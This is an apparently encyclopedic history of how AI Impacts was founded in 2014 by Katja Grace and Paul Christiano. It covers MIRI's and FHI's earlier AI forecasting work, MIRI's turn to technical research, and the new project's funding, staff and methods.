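# The Founding of AI Impacts in 2014 and the Move of AI Prediction Research from MIRI and FHI

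## AI prediction at MIRI and FHI before 2014

AI Impacts is a research project on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014. Its early studies dealt with when machines might match people at most kinds of mental work and how abruptly that might happen. Researchers at two small organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, had already worked on many of these questions. They had spent the previous three years polling experts, collecting old predictions and measuring how fast software improves. AI Impacts took over their questions and some of their data, and Grace had done one of the earlier studies herself.

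AI Impacts grew out of effective altruism and cause prioritisation. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how a given sum of money, or a career, can do the most good. Cause prioritisation means comparing whole problems, such as malaria and nuclear war, before choosing a charity or project.

### The two institutes and who paid for them

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, their declared purpose was to create a "Friendly" AI that could improve itself, meaning one whose goals would be good for people. By January 2013 the institute had a broader mission, "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society." It took its present name that month,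 so older papers call it the Singularity Institute. It had agreed to the change in December 2012, when a separate organisation, Singularity University, bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute wanted to prevent confusion between the two organisations (MIRI 2013). Luke Muehlhauser was its executive director from 2011 to 2015 and wrote a good deal of its material on forecasting.

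MIRI relied on gifts from individuals. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists its income for the twelve months from March 2013. The programmer Jed McCaleb made the largest gift, $525,000 worth of the cryptocurrency XRP. The investor Peter Thiel, a supporter since a matching campaign in the winter of 2005–06, gave $250,000, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, gave $100,000. Other individuals gave $690,000, including some matching money from employers. MIRI had begun applying to grantmakers in late 2013 but had not yet received any money from them. Muehlhauser asked nearly all the donors who had given more than $3,000 how they first came across MIRI. About 35 replied, and 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, two blogs about rational thinking.

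The blog Overcoming Bias began at FHI in November 2006 with several contributors and later became the personal blog of Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study what he and his colleagues saw as the biggest questions about humanity's future, and he directed it until it closed in April 2024. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg's (2024) insider history, includes the blog in FHI's early outreach work, though he warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

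FHI's first money came from James Martin, a technology writer turned philanthropist. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute. Sandberg gives the later amounts. The Oxford school that Martin had endowed provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 for research on the effects of future technologies. Amlin, a reinsurance company, paid £0.9 million from 2013 to 2016 for a joint project on risk in the insurance business. Private donors gave £760,000 before 2016.

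The two institutes thus depended on different people. Most of MIRI's donors shared its worries before they gave, and Muehlhauser found it very hard to recruit donors who did not. FHI's researchers had an Oxford faculty around them, and in the early years, when the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. Both institutes had small budgets. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an undated overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, puts each at about $1 million a year.

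MIRI worked on AI from the start, but FHI took it up gradually. FHI's first large project was on the ethics of human enhancement, such as using drugs to improve memory or concentration. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired Stuart Armstrong that year to research the technical side of AI safety.

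### Why both wanted a date

In MIRI's 2013 essay *When Will AI Be Created?*, Muehlhauser set out the practical case for predicting when AI would arrive. He began with a 2009 online conversation between Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT. Both accepted that the laws of physics allow machines smarter than people. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that someone would build one within one to ten decades, while Aaronson found a few thousand years more reasonable. Muehlhauser argued that people should start at once on making sure it turns out well if Yudkowsky was right, but could leave AI alone for now and work on other global problems if Aaronson was. On this view, few pieces of information were more valuable than the date, because it could change what people should do. This argument from cause prioritisation holds even for a reader who has no opinion on whether the date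 will be early or late.

FHI had a similar reason, and Bostrom was also finishing a book. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) write that some people worried that highly capable and dangerous AI would arrive within a few decades, while others ignored the matter or thought it science fiction. They wanted to find out how expert opinion was distributed, and they told the experts they contacted that the answers would also go into Bostrom's book.

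MIRI also asked what would happen after machines reached human level. Yudkowsky and others expected that such machines might do AI research themselves and produce better machines, which would do the research better still, in a runaway process called an intelligence explosion. How long this would take depends partly on how quickly people or machines can improve software, and whether improvement comes in small steps or large jumps. Large jumps would let a group that got ahead stay ahead. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) therefore looked at the history of ordinary algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs follow, for a first indication of what to expect. She also gave reasons why progress after human-level AI might be faster than anything in that history, including that machines smarter than humans would probably be more productive researchers.

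### The terms

Muehlhauser classed all this as strategic research. In MIRI's review of its 2013 work, he defined this as research into how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to push it in a good direction. Finding out how fast chess programs have improved is one example. MIRI had a separate heading, Friendly AI research, for work such as proving a theorem about how an AI could rewrite its own code without changing its goals. Muehlhauser noted that strategic research was the part of cause prioritisation concerned with superintelligence. One of his aims for it was to do a little initial work on a question so that researchers elsewhere could take it up more easily, and he gave Grace's study as an example.

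An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach some stated level, usually human level. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 (a machine passes if a person conversing with it in writing cannot tell it from a human). Hanson argued in 1994 that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. This prediction has a condition and a consequence but no year. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who was a researcher at MIRI, class it as a scenario rather than a timeline.

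Human-level AI means AI that can do roughly what people can do. A chess program that beats the world champion does not qualify, because it cannot write a letter or comfort a friend. Researchers have defined the term in different ways. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) asked about a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those requiring scientific creativity, common sense and social skills. Armstrong and Sotala required only cognitive performance comparable to a human's, and Müller and Bostrom defined it in terms of professions. Two people who predict different years may therefore have different machines in mind, so a comparison between surveys has to start with their wording.

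Forecasters can also differ in how they arrive at a year. Someone estimating how long a new kitchen will take can add up the steps in the builder's plan or ask the neighbours how long theirs took. The second approach is called the outside view, and it means forecasting from past rates or similar cases rather than from the details of the case at hand. In an example from Armstrong and Sotala, transistor counts, hard-drive sizes and network capacity have all grown exponentially, and AI belongs to the same family, so it should develop along a similar curve. This method doesn't require knowing how to build a human-level machine, which nobody understood in 2012. Its weakness is that the forecast depends on the choice of family, since a forecaster who grouped AI with unsolved problems in mathematics would expect much less regular progress.

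Selection bias arises when the people or cases on record differ systematically from those that are missing. A person who expects AI soon has more reason to publish a date or travel to an AI conference than one who expects it in five hundred years. In MIRI's essay, Muehlhauser raised this objection to most of the surveys then available, and thought it probably applied to collections of published predictions too. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar point about their own poll, describing its respondents as "an already self-selected group". Measurements have the same problem. Grace pointed out that writers may choose to discuss an algorithm because it has improved quickly, and she trusted contests that set their problems in advance more than success stories told afterwards.

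### The prediction work of 2011 to 2014

By the time AI Impacts began, researchers at the two institutes had produced the following:

- Sandberg and Bostrom, both of FHI, polled participants at the institute's January 2011 conference on machine intelligence. The evidence is expert opinion, from 35 completed questionnaires and a response rate of about 41%.
- Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter built the MIRI predictions dataset at the Singularity Institute by searching the literature back to the 1950s for public statements about the future of AI. They found 257, of which 95 counted as timelines.
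- Armstrong and Sotala, from FHI and MIRI respectively, analysed that dataset in 2012. They set it beside psychological research on the kinds of task at which experts judge well or badly.
- Armstrong and Sotala, with FHI's administrator Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, followed this in 2014 with case studies of famous predictions. MIRI's *New Paper* announcement lists five, from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI research began, to Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives that an advanced AI might have.
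- Müller and Bostrom, of FHI, sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. They drew the names from conferences on the theory of AI and on general AI, a Greek professional association, and a list of the 100 most-cited authors in the field.
- Grace measured trends for MIRI, using records of how programs had improved in six areas, among them chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, and machine learning. MIRI (2013) released her report on 2 August.
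- Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI research associate, and Alex Mennen, a student at Berkeley, offered a theoretical argument about probabilities in December 2013. As MIRI's *New Paper* explains, they did not try to predict when general AI will arrive, but when people will have a clear idea of how much work remains.

These items differ a good deal in how directly they bear on when human-level AI might arrive. The surveys and the dataset record what people believed, which is evidence about AI only to the extent that those people had some way of knowing. Grace measured what had actually happened, but only in narrow fields, so applying her results to human-level AI requires a further argument.

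The institutes also helped with each other's projects. The 2012 paper had one author from each, and the file name of its spreadsheet includes the initials of both. In 2013 MIRI staff spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and more than 15 on early drafts of Hanson's book about whole brain emulation, the idea of scanning a human brain and running a copy of it on a computer. MIRI published four strategic or expository papers that year, two of which were on prediction, one by Grace and the other by Fallenstein and Mennen.

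Grace was a visiting fellow at MIRI when she wrote her study. Christiano, who would start AI Impacts with her, was not an author of any of the prediction studies listed above. He knew MIRI through its mathematical research. MIRI (2013) lists him, then at UC Berkeley, as one of four participants in its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, in November 2012. The others were Yudkowsky and two people from Google, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász.

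## Why MIRI cut back its forecasting work, 2013 to 2015

Before Grace's study of algorithms came out in August 2013, MIRI had already decided to do less forecasting research. Its staff spent dozens of hours on planning between January and March of that year and took advice from more than 20 outsiders. In April, Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and make the mathematics of Friendly AI its research priority. Strategic research, which included forecasting, would get a minority of the research budget (MIRI, 2013).

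### The reasons given in April 2013

Strategic research continued. Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, was expected to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. Yudkowsky had spent most of the first three months on it, writing about how much each improvement a self-improving AI made to itself would help it improve further. Muehlhauser also thought that more strategic research would be very valuable if it was good. He limited it mostly because of what MIRI could get for its money.

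He thought good strategic research was hard to buy. Very few people had both the knowledge and the analytic ability to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. He expected Bostrom's book to help. He also thought MIRI had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research, because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop its technical side and FHI was already working on strategy.

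The remaining reason was that mathematical work could attract academics more easily than strategic research. Strategic research on AI crosses several disciplines, is necessarily speculative, and rests on assumptions that other researchers may not share, such as that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without accepting those assumptions. Muehlhauser gave the example of a draft result that MIRI had posted on its blog. Within hours, Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had read it and commented.

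The draft had come out of MIRI's first research workshop, which Christiano attended in November 2012. Workshops were also cheap, at about $5,000 each, and Muehlhauser preferred them to hiring because they let MIRI test quickly what kind of research programme would work. In April 2013 he had one completed workshop to judge from, and a second was under way. Gowers's comment was good evidence that mathematicians would look at such work, but it was not evidence of whether the work would make AI safer.

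### The dispute over neglecting strategy

Wei Dai, a programmer who often wrote about AI on LessWrong, thought MIRI had its priorities wrong. His *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane* (2013) asked about the biases that might affect people building a Friendly AI, but in the comments he and Muehlhauser argued about strategy. Dai wrote that too few talented people were working on strategy and that he saw no downside to interesting more of them in it. He thought MIRI could post strategic problems on LessWrong, or hold workshops on them as it did for mathematics. He said it was making "almost no efforts" of this sort while pushing hard to popularise Friendly AI research. He suspected that this push did net harm, because it could bring forward the arrival of advanced AI.

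Muehlhauser replied on 2 September 2013 that "almost no efforts" was wrong. He had begun a series of LessWrong posts, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, and was publishing analyses and expert interviews on MIRI's blog. He was also supervising unpublished strategic research. MIRI had for years paid Shulman mostly to work on strategy, and most of its publications were also about strategy. Dai conceded that he followed LessWrong more closely than MIRI's blog and had missed the work published there.

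They still disagreed about how much effort new insights would take. Muehlhauser thought that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others had found most of the easy ones over the previous 15 years, and that finding more would now take a lot of effort. Bostrom's book had taken many person-years, and Muehlhauser was not sure it contained anything new to insiders. He had the same doubt about Grace's study and the Yudkowsky paper on self-improvement that it followed up. Both had taken a lot of work, and he thought they only set up the problem and showed what someone would have to do "on a much larger scale" to learn something new.

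Dai answered that he found it fairly easy to write down strategic thoughts, and that LessWrong readers received them well. He said it was "crazy" if Yudkowsky and Shulman had thought of these things years ago and never published them, since other people could not check unpublished ideas. He concluded that outsiders only needed to catch up with what was public, and that Muehlhauser was wrongly discouraging people by suggesting they had to catch up with what insiders knew.

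Muehlhauser agreed about the backlog. He had been trying to get the ideas written up since he arrived in April 2011. Paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not make them write faster, he said, and paying others to interview them and write up notes had mostly failed unless he did the writing himself. He then proposed lowering his own standards to get more written. On 27 September he published a rougher kind of post, with quick thoughts on whether making people more intelligent would help with Friendly AI. He later reported that the experiment seemed to have failed.

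Dai had the stronger argument on this point. Muehlhauser's difficulty was mainly with getting particular people to write down what they already knew, and it doesn't follow that useful public research was expensive for anyone else. Muehlhauser himself said that an outsider could, for example, collect data on how intelligence improves. Yudkowsky's paper and Grace's report described in detail what data to collect, and Grace could send further notes to anyone who asked.

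### Whether mathematics attracts better people

Muehlhauser gave a further reason that autumn in comments on another LessWrong post, *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*. He argued that technical research was better than technology forecasting or philosophy at attracting the most intelligent young people in the world, and that some of them would later turn to strategy. Focusing on mathematics might therefore do more for strategic research in the long run than focusing on strategic research directly.

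His example was Christiano, who had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written a paper on quantum money with Scott Aaronson before he was 20. Christiano first became interested in AI safety through the technical puzzle of how to confine an AI using cryptography. He then spent more than 200 hours talking with Shulman, and Muehlhauser now counted Christiano among the most useful people working on superintelligence strategy.

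The example fits the argument, and more so in hindsight, because Christiano helped start AI Impacts the following year. But it is a single case, and Muehlhauser chose it because it had turned out well. It also depended on Shulman, whom MIRI was paying to work on strategy. Without someone like him to talk to, a gifted mathematician might never have made the switch. Dai had already suggested that people who came for the theory of Friendly AI might instead become interested in building more capable AI.

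Muehlhauser repeated the argument in person on 27 October 2013, when he and Yudkowsky met three critics of MIRI's approach from the effective altruism movement: Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of GiveWell, and two Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt in computer science and Dario Amodei in biophysics (MIRI, 2014). In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser says he changed his mind at the beginning of 2013 and came to favour technical research over strategy. He wanted the cleverest people he could find to think about strategy as well, and was starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book that would include some of the workshop participants. Steinhardt said the point about intelligence was oversimplified, because people have different skills and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the job.

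Muehlhauser gave two more reasons in both the transcript and his LessWrong comments. First, other groups now did the strategy work, rationality training and community building that had occupied MIRI for most of its history. These groups included FHI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality, which had split off from MIRI. Second, he expected to learn some strategic facts only by trying to build a Friendly AI, such as how much harder that is than building any AI at all. When Dai asked what strategic information the technical work had produced so far, Muehlhauser answered, "Very little so far; we haven't been doing this for long."

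### What MIRI learned from its strategic research in 2013

In his February 2014 review of a year of MIRI's work, Muehlhauser added a reason that was less prominent in the April strategy. MIRI had learned little from its strategic research about the questions it most cared about. It was hard to get inexpensive evidence that would settle an important unknown such as AI timelines. Interviews with specialists had only slightly changed the staff's views, for example on how long computer chips would keep improving.

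Muehlhauser thought it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get "a 2:1 Bayesian update" on one such question, meaning evidence that doubles the odds of one answer against another. For example, someone who gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2050 would raise that to about 67% after a 2:1 update in favour of the earlier period. Because the stakes were so high, he did not think people should give up, but he wanted many more researchers to share the work.

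For 2014 he planned to change the kind of strategic work MIRI did. An interview took only a few hours of staff time, while a short analysis took 5 to 25 person-hours and a long one 10 to 60. He therefore planned at least four interviews a month. He also wanted to explain finished research before starting anything new, and to publish short descriptions of projects for graduate students, who were asking MIRI what they could work on.

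Grace wrote one of these descriptions, *Project guide*, with Muehlhauser. They suggest that a student with a background in computer science compile a list of concrete ways an AI that outperformed people at any mental job might gain influence over world affairs. They set out a method, name journals that might take the result and recommend talking to Bostrom. They also tell the student to check that none of the ideas would be dangerous to publish. The guide is undated, but it refers to *Superintelligence* as forthcoming, so Grace was working with Muehlhauser on strategic questions before the book appeared in 2014.

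There was some reason to doubt that outsiders would take up such questions on their own. Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote to the review that Yudkowsky's paper had made Grace's study possible, but that MIRI still had to commission it.

### The plan of June 2014

In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that events since April 2013 had made him more confident in the new direction. The technical research had progressed on many fronts. Other organisations' outreach had also been so successful that AI researchers were starting to ask what they and their students could do, and MIRI wanted to have a technical agenda ready for them. MIRI would finish a few pending strategic projects, then do less strategic work and leave most of it to FHI, "plus CSER and FLI if they hire researchers, plus some others."

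CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and FLI is the Future of Life Institute, which Muehlhauser placed at MIT. Both were new, and he credited them mainly with outreach. Their part depended on hiring researchers, so FHI was the only organisation he named without a condition.

The plan does not name AI Impacts or Grace. Muehlhauser mentioned Christiano in it, but as the lead organiser of SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically talented teenagers that MIRI intended to keep helping to fund. He added that Christiano often came to MIRI's workshops. Muehlhauser may or may not have had Grace and Christiano in mind when he wrote "some others".

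The June 2014 plan cannot rule out an understanding between MIRI and the founders of AI Impacts, because a published plan is much weaker evidence of private agreements than of what an organisation intended and roughly how it meant to divide its money and staff time. MIRI's published account of these years also has known gaps. Participants in the October 2013 meeting edited the transcript partly to protect privacy, and they dropped a couple of points from the published summary because they could not agree on the wording. In 2015 MIRI released no mid-year plan, as its *2015 in review* (2016) notes. The June 2014 plan does show that MIRI named others when it told its supporters who would take over most of its strategic research.

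### Output in 2014 and the earmarked money

In his March 2015 review of 2014, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had reduced its strategic research as planned but still published a sizable amount. The table compares his figures with those for 2013. Strategic research here includes work that explained earlier findings, though he had previously treated such work as a separate category.

| MIRI's output | 2013 | 2014 |
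|---|---|---|
| Strategic papers and book chapters | 12 | 5 |
| Strategic analyses, mostly blog posts | 23 | 15 |
| Expert interviews | 16 | 54 |
| Technical papers and reports | 10 | 14 |

The number of interviews more than tripled even as the programme declined, because MIRI had begun nearly all of them in 2013 or early 2014, when Muehlhauser still favoured them. Halfway through 2014, MIRI gave them a lower priority because they seemed to be yielding less and less.

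The fall in papers is harder to interpret. Four of the twelve from 2013 were book chapters written in 2011 and 2012. Two of the five from 2014, one on selecting embryos for intelligence and one on the need for Friendly AI, were already in the 2013 count. Excluding the four chapters and the two repeats, the total fell from eight to three. Only one of the three was mainly about forecasting, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh's case studies of famous AI predictions. Several of the blog analyses were closer to what AI Impacts would do, including those on trends in information technology and the distribution of the world's computing power.

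Over the same period MIRI grew from one full-time technical researcher to four. Muehlhauser described the wider field as a division of labour, in which MIRI had chosen to specialise in the technical problems of making advanced AI safe while accepting that there were "forecasting and political challenges as well".

At the end of the review, MIRI's plans for the next few months included contributing more articles to AI Impacts until its earmarked funding for that work ran out. MIRI could not simply have moved this money to mathematics, because it had been given specifically for the AI Impacts articles. In a footnote, Muehlhauser added that MIRI was happy to support such strategic research if it came with earmarked funding and needed little management, but was otherwise concentrating on its technical programme.

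The word "additional" implies that MIRI had already contributed some articles. Muehlhauser did not say who gave the money, how much they gave or on what terms. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014, and none of the large sources he listed is labeled as being for AI Impacts.

The condition about management is as informative as the one about money, because MIRI was short of staff time as well as funds. Muehlhauser blamed most of the technical programme's growth shortfall in 2014 on a lack of staff capacity. A forecasting project that brought its own funding and largely managed itself would take little money or staff time from that programme.

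## How AI Impacts began

In 2014, according to AI Impacts, Grace and Christiano were trying to work out how to prioritise philanthropic causes, using structured arguments and repeated rounds of discussion. They turned to AI when they realised how little anyone had researched or written down about its risks. Many decisions depended on the subject, including some of their own, and there seemed to be plenty of useful projects to do.

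The founders changed the format at the same time, because they had found structured arguments fragile. For example, a structured argument for spending money on AI safety might claim that machines will reach human level this century, that the change will be fast, and that early preparation will help. If a critic refutes one of these claims, the conclusion no longer follows. The founders replaced this format with what they called a "knowledge web", which has separate pages for separate questions. A bad estimate of when human-level AI will arrive then does not undermine the page about how fast things will change.

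This account mentions Christiano's job at the Alignment Research Center, which he founded in 2021, so AI Impacts wrote or revised it years after the events. Documents from 2014 support the part about ranking causes but are less informative about when the founders turned to AI.

### What Christiano hoped for from ranking causes

In March 2014 Pablo interviewed Christiano for *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*. Christiano was then a research associate at MIRI and a research advisor at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good.

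Grace was studying the same subject. For *Cause prioritization research*, Grace (2014) asked who was doing such work, who funded it and who used it. The philosopher Nick Beckstead helped her, and they had conversations with eight people. She called the study a "shallow investigation", GiveWell's term for a quick first look at a cause. Her email exchange with Christiano on 26 March is reproduced word for word in Christiano and Grace's *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research*. Grace identified herself as a research assistant at MIRI and warned readers that Christiano was her boyfriend, so they should be somewhat skeptical of his inclusion as an expert.

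Christiano thought cause prioritisation was a strong contender for the best thing anyone could be doing at the time. He expected people to build up expertise slowly, rather than find a charity twice as good as the existing favourites within a year. He would not have been surprised if the best philanthropy eventually became ten or a hundred times as effective as it was then. Few people worked on cause prioritisation, he said, because few philanthropists wanted to do the most good wherever that might be, and because people invested little in expensive groundwork that would mainly benefit others.

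Grace asked why he would compare causes rather than individual charities. He answered that judging a charity takes a deep understanding of its field, which nobody can acquire in a month, so a funder must first decide which fields are worth learning about. He also said that there are too many charities to examine and that they change, while a finding about a whole field is useful to more people and for longer. He admitted that he had reached these views mostly by reasoning from first principles, but added that GiveWell had come to a similar conclusion from practical experience.

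Some of his advice reads like a plan for AI Impacts. He said the most straightforwardly good thing to do was to take small questions that bore on how promising particular causes were, and combine the data and expert opinion on each one well, to add to a common stock of knowledge. He also rejected the idea that such research was pointless because funders would ignore it. He thought the main obstacle was that the research was not yet good enough, and he was confident that good arguments could influence at least a few million dollars a year.

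AI came up only once in the exchange. When Grace asked for examples of valuable past research, Christiano included the arguments about existential risk and AI that had influenced many effective altruists. He thought most of their benefit would come only after someone had clarified them and worked them out more robustly. Christiano therefore already saw the need for this work in March 2014, which fits the founders' later statement that they were struck by how little documentation there was. But neither of them mentioned a plan to do the work themselves, so the conversation does not show when the change of subject happened.

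### The first site and the relaunch

The first version of the website was online by about the beginning of September 2014. According to an AI-generated abstract of Muehlhauser's *MIRI's September Newsletter* (2014), MIRI announced that Christiano and Grace had launched a site about AI. Some references, including the EA Forum's *AI Impacts*, date this newsletter to 1 July 2014. That cannot be right, because Muehlhauser also thanked donors in it for completing a fundraising challenge on 15 August. The launch may therefore have come two months or more after MIRI's June plan to leave most strategic research to others.

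MIRI then received a donation specifically for improving the site. *An improved "AI Impacts" website*, a MIRI post that the EA Forum dates to 11 January 2015, credits the original site to Christiano, a "frequent MIRI collaborator", and Grace, a "part-time MIRI researcher". With their help, MIRI moved the content to a sturdier platform that was easier to navigate, and improved some of the content. The post does not name the donor or give the amount.

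Grace opened the project's blog on 9 January. Her first post, *The AI Impacts Blog* (Grace, 2015), gave two premises for the project. The first was that the details of how human-level AI arrives matter. People with seven years to prepare should do different things from people with seventy, and a transition that takes a week is very different from one that takes a decade. The second was that existing data and reasoning can substantially improve people's guesses about these details. For example, researchers can follow progress in parts of AI or estimate how much computer hardware would match a human brain.

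Muehlhauser had argued for something like the first premise in 2013. He was much less hopeful about the second, because MIRI had learned so little from its own strategic research. Grace was relying on many small pieces of evidence that were each easy to gather. No single page could show who was right, since the value of the approach depended on what the pages showed together.

Grace called the site "something like a (brief) encyclopedia of semi-original AI forecasting research", and she and Christiano were its only authors. Two aims in the post connect the site with the earlier project on causes. Grace wanted to help people decide whether preparing for AI was more urgent than other problems. She also hoped to find better ways of reaching reasonable views in general, and said AI Impacts might try new methods of organising information and resolving disagreements. Once the blog was running,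 she also introduced the project on LessWrong, warning that the site covered only a small fraction of the questions readers might have.

### Workshops, money and staff

The relaunched project held its first workshop with Hanson that month. Grace (2015) announced in *Event* that it would take place in a private home in Berkeley on the afternoon of Monday 26 January and last two or three hours. The subject was "multipolar" scenarios, in which society continues to contain many agents with similar amounts of influence, rather than a single winner who takes everything. The organisers wanted a list of concrete research projects. Suggestions included asking AI experts whether advanced AI would probably come from the military, business or academia, and finding out whether confining an AI would still be useful in a world with many of them.

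Two weeks later, Grace (2015) published the resulting list in *Multipolar research questions*, partly to give ideas to people considering applying for new research grants from the Future of Life Institute. Hanson returned on 30 July for a workshop on method, which Grace (2015) announced in a second *Event* post. The participants would choose about three specific questions about the future and work out together how to answer them, mainly with the tools of economics.

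The project had very little money. It opened a donations page on 21 May 2015, according to AI Impacts (2015). On 4 July, in *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced its first two grants:

- FHI gave $8,700 for work until September 2015.
- The Future of Life Institute gave $49,310 for a further year.

Together these would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

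Grace had now received one of the grants she had encouraged others to apply for. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had funded the grant programme, as Kumar (2016) notes in *AI Researcher Katja Grace*. The grant summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* (2023) names two studies already under way, one comparing the brain with supercomputers and one looking for sudden jumps in past technologies. It also commits the project to putting its articles in the public domain.

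Donors earmarked $80,480 for AI Impacts in 2015, about 5% of the $1,584,109 that MIRI received in contributions that year. This probably includes the Future of Life Institute's grant, because MIRI administered that grant and counted the institute's money among its contributions. If so, the remaining $31,170 came from other sources. AI Impacts produced 31 articles and 27 blog posts that year.

Grace did most of the visible work. In an update on 24 November, Grace (2015) introduced two new researchers who had joined to try out the work, both software engineers who had recently moved from Seattle. Stephanie Zolayvar, formerly at Google, was investigating supposed cases of sudden progress and interpreting a series of interviews with AI researchers. She had also written a glossary of terms used in discussions of AI risk. John Salvatier, formerly at Amazon, was conducting interviews alongside Grace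 and helping to design a new survey.

The date Christiano left is less clear. He was an author in January 2015, and AI Impacts now lists him as a past contributor without giving dates. In July 2016 MIRI called AI Impacts "Katja Grace's" project, and Kumar also described it as hers that September. Christiano had probably stepped back by then, although they might have described it the same way if he was still contributing a little.

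### Splitting a question until someone can check it

Grace's first blog post gives an example of how the project divides its questions. She first asked whether AI would pass human level in a sudden spurt or through gradual progress. Nobody could look up the answer in 2015, so she asked whether AI software often improves in jumps. She then asked when any technology improves that way, and finally why explosives made such a jump with nuclear weapons. This last question is about history, so a researcher can start to answer it by reading.

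She illustrated the same method in Filan's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 podcast interview, using the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibres from their seeds. Eli Whitney is famous for inventing one in the 1790s. His machine is a case of sudden progress if earlier gins were much worse, but only one more step in a gradual improvement if fairly good ones already existed. A researcher can check historical records to find out what gins were like just before Whitney's. A collection of such cases shows how often technologies improve suddenly and in what circumstances, and a reader can use it to form an expectation about AI.

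A historian may be quite sure about the cotton gins of 1790, but each step from those facts to a conclusion about AI is less certain, because one machine is little evidence about technology in general and AI may not behave like other technologies. Grace accepted part of this problem. She told Filan that outsiders would find it hard to use the answers to low-level questions unless they were working on the larger questions themselves. The page that other people had mentioned as particularly useful was much closer to those larger questions. It lists the arguments for expecting fast progress around human level, along with counterarguments.

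Even so, she preferred projects that add a fact to what people know. A reader who disagrees with her about AI can still use a fact about cotton gins, but has less reason to trust her overall judgment. She also thought people were too slow to check abstract claims. For example, people often said that AI goes quickly from mediocre human to superhuman performance. She said the first chess programs played at roughly amateur level, and it took about 50 years for programs to surpass the best players. She had not examined every field systematically, but at a glance decades seemed common.

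Because of this approach, each page opens with its takeaway and then supports it, so a reader can stop at the answer or read on to check it. Filan, who was an academic, recalled a page on how long mathematicians take to solve conjectures. It gave only the data, the method, a graph and the answer. He thought academics would have written something longer and tied it more closely to other work.

Grace said the difference was intentional, because a discussion often needed only a rough calculation that nobody had done. Once a researcher had done it, it was usually right to move on and return only if someone needed a more exact figure. She admitted that often only bad methods were available for a question. The group did more historical work partly because Grace's background was in human ecology and philosophy, which left her less equipped to run projects that needed deep knowledge of machine learning.

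By 2021 the group had far more questions than it could answer, and kept them in a large spreadsheet. The last time the staff had seriously tried to choose among them, they gave each project an intuitive score for how useful it would be and how well they could do it, then debated the projects on which their scores differed. Funders' wishes sometimes affected the choice too.

### A new project or MIRI's old work

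MIRI gave a different account in its review of 2015, writing that since the beginning of that year, the new forecasting and strategy research it supported had appeared on Grace's "independent" AI Impacts project. A reader who saw only this account might conclude that MIRI had moved its forecasting programme to AI Impacts.

Several facts support that reading. Both founders had positions at MIRI in 2014, and Grace's was paid. MIRI received the donation for the rebuild and did some of the work. It also administered the grant from the Future of Life Institute, and the grant summary lists Grace as an investigator at MIRI. This arrangement resembles what American charities call fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and accounts for money on behalf of a project that has no legal status of its own. MIRI also treated the output as partly its own. It listed AI Impacts among "our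 online tools and webpages" in the same review that called it independent. Its December 2015 newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute reposted as *MIRI's December newsletter is live* (2015), put new AI Impacts posts under MIRI's research updates. The project's collection of old AI predictions also came from MIRI, as Grace acknowledged in May 2015.

The evidence better supports the founders' account of how the project started. The site existed before MIRI received money to improve it, and MIRI credited Christiano and Grace with creating it. Their interest in comparing causes is documented from March 2014, and comparing causes was still part of the project's stated purpose ten months later. MIRI's June 2014 plan did not name them among those who would take over its strategic research. It is unclear whether Grace built the first site partly during her paid hours at MIRI. If she did, the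 project's start would look less independent.

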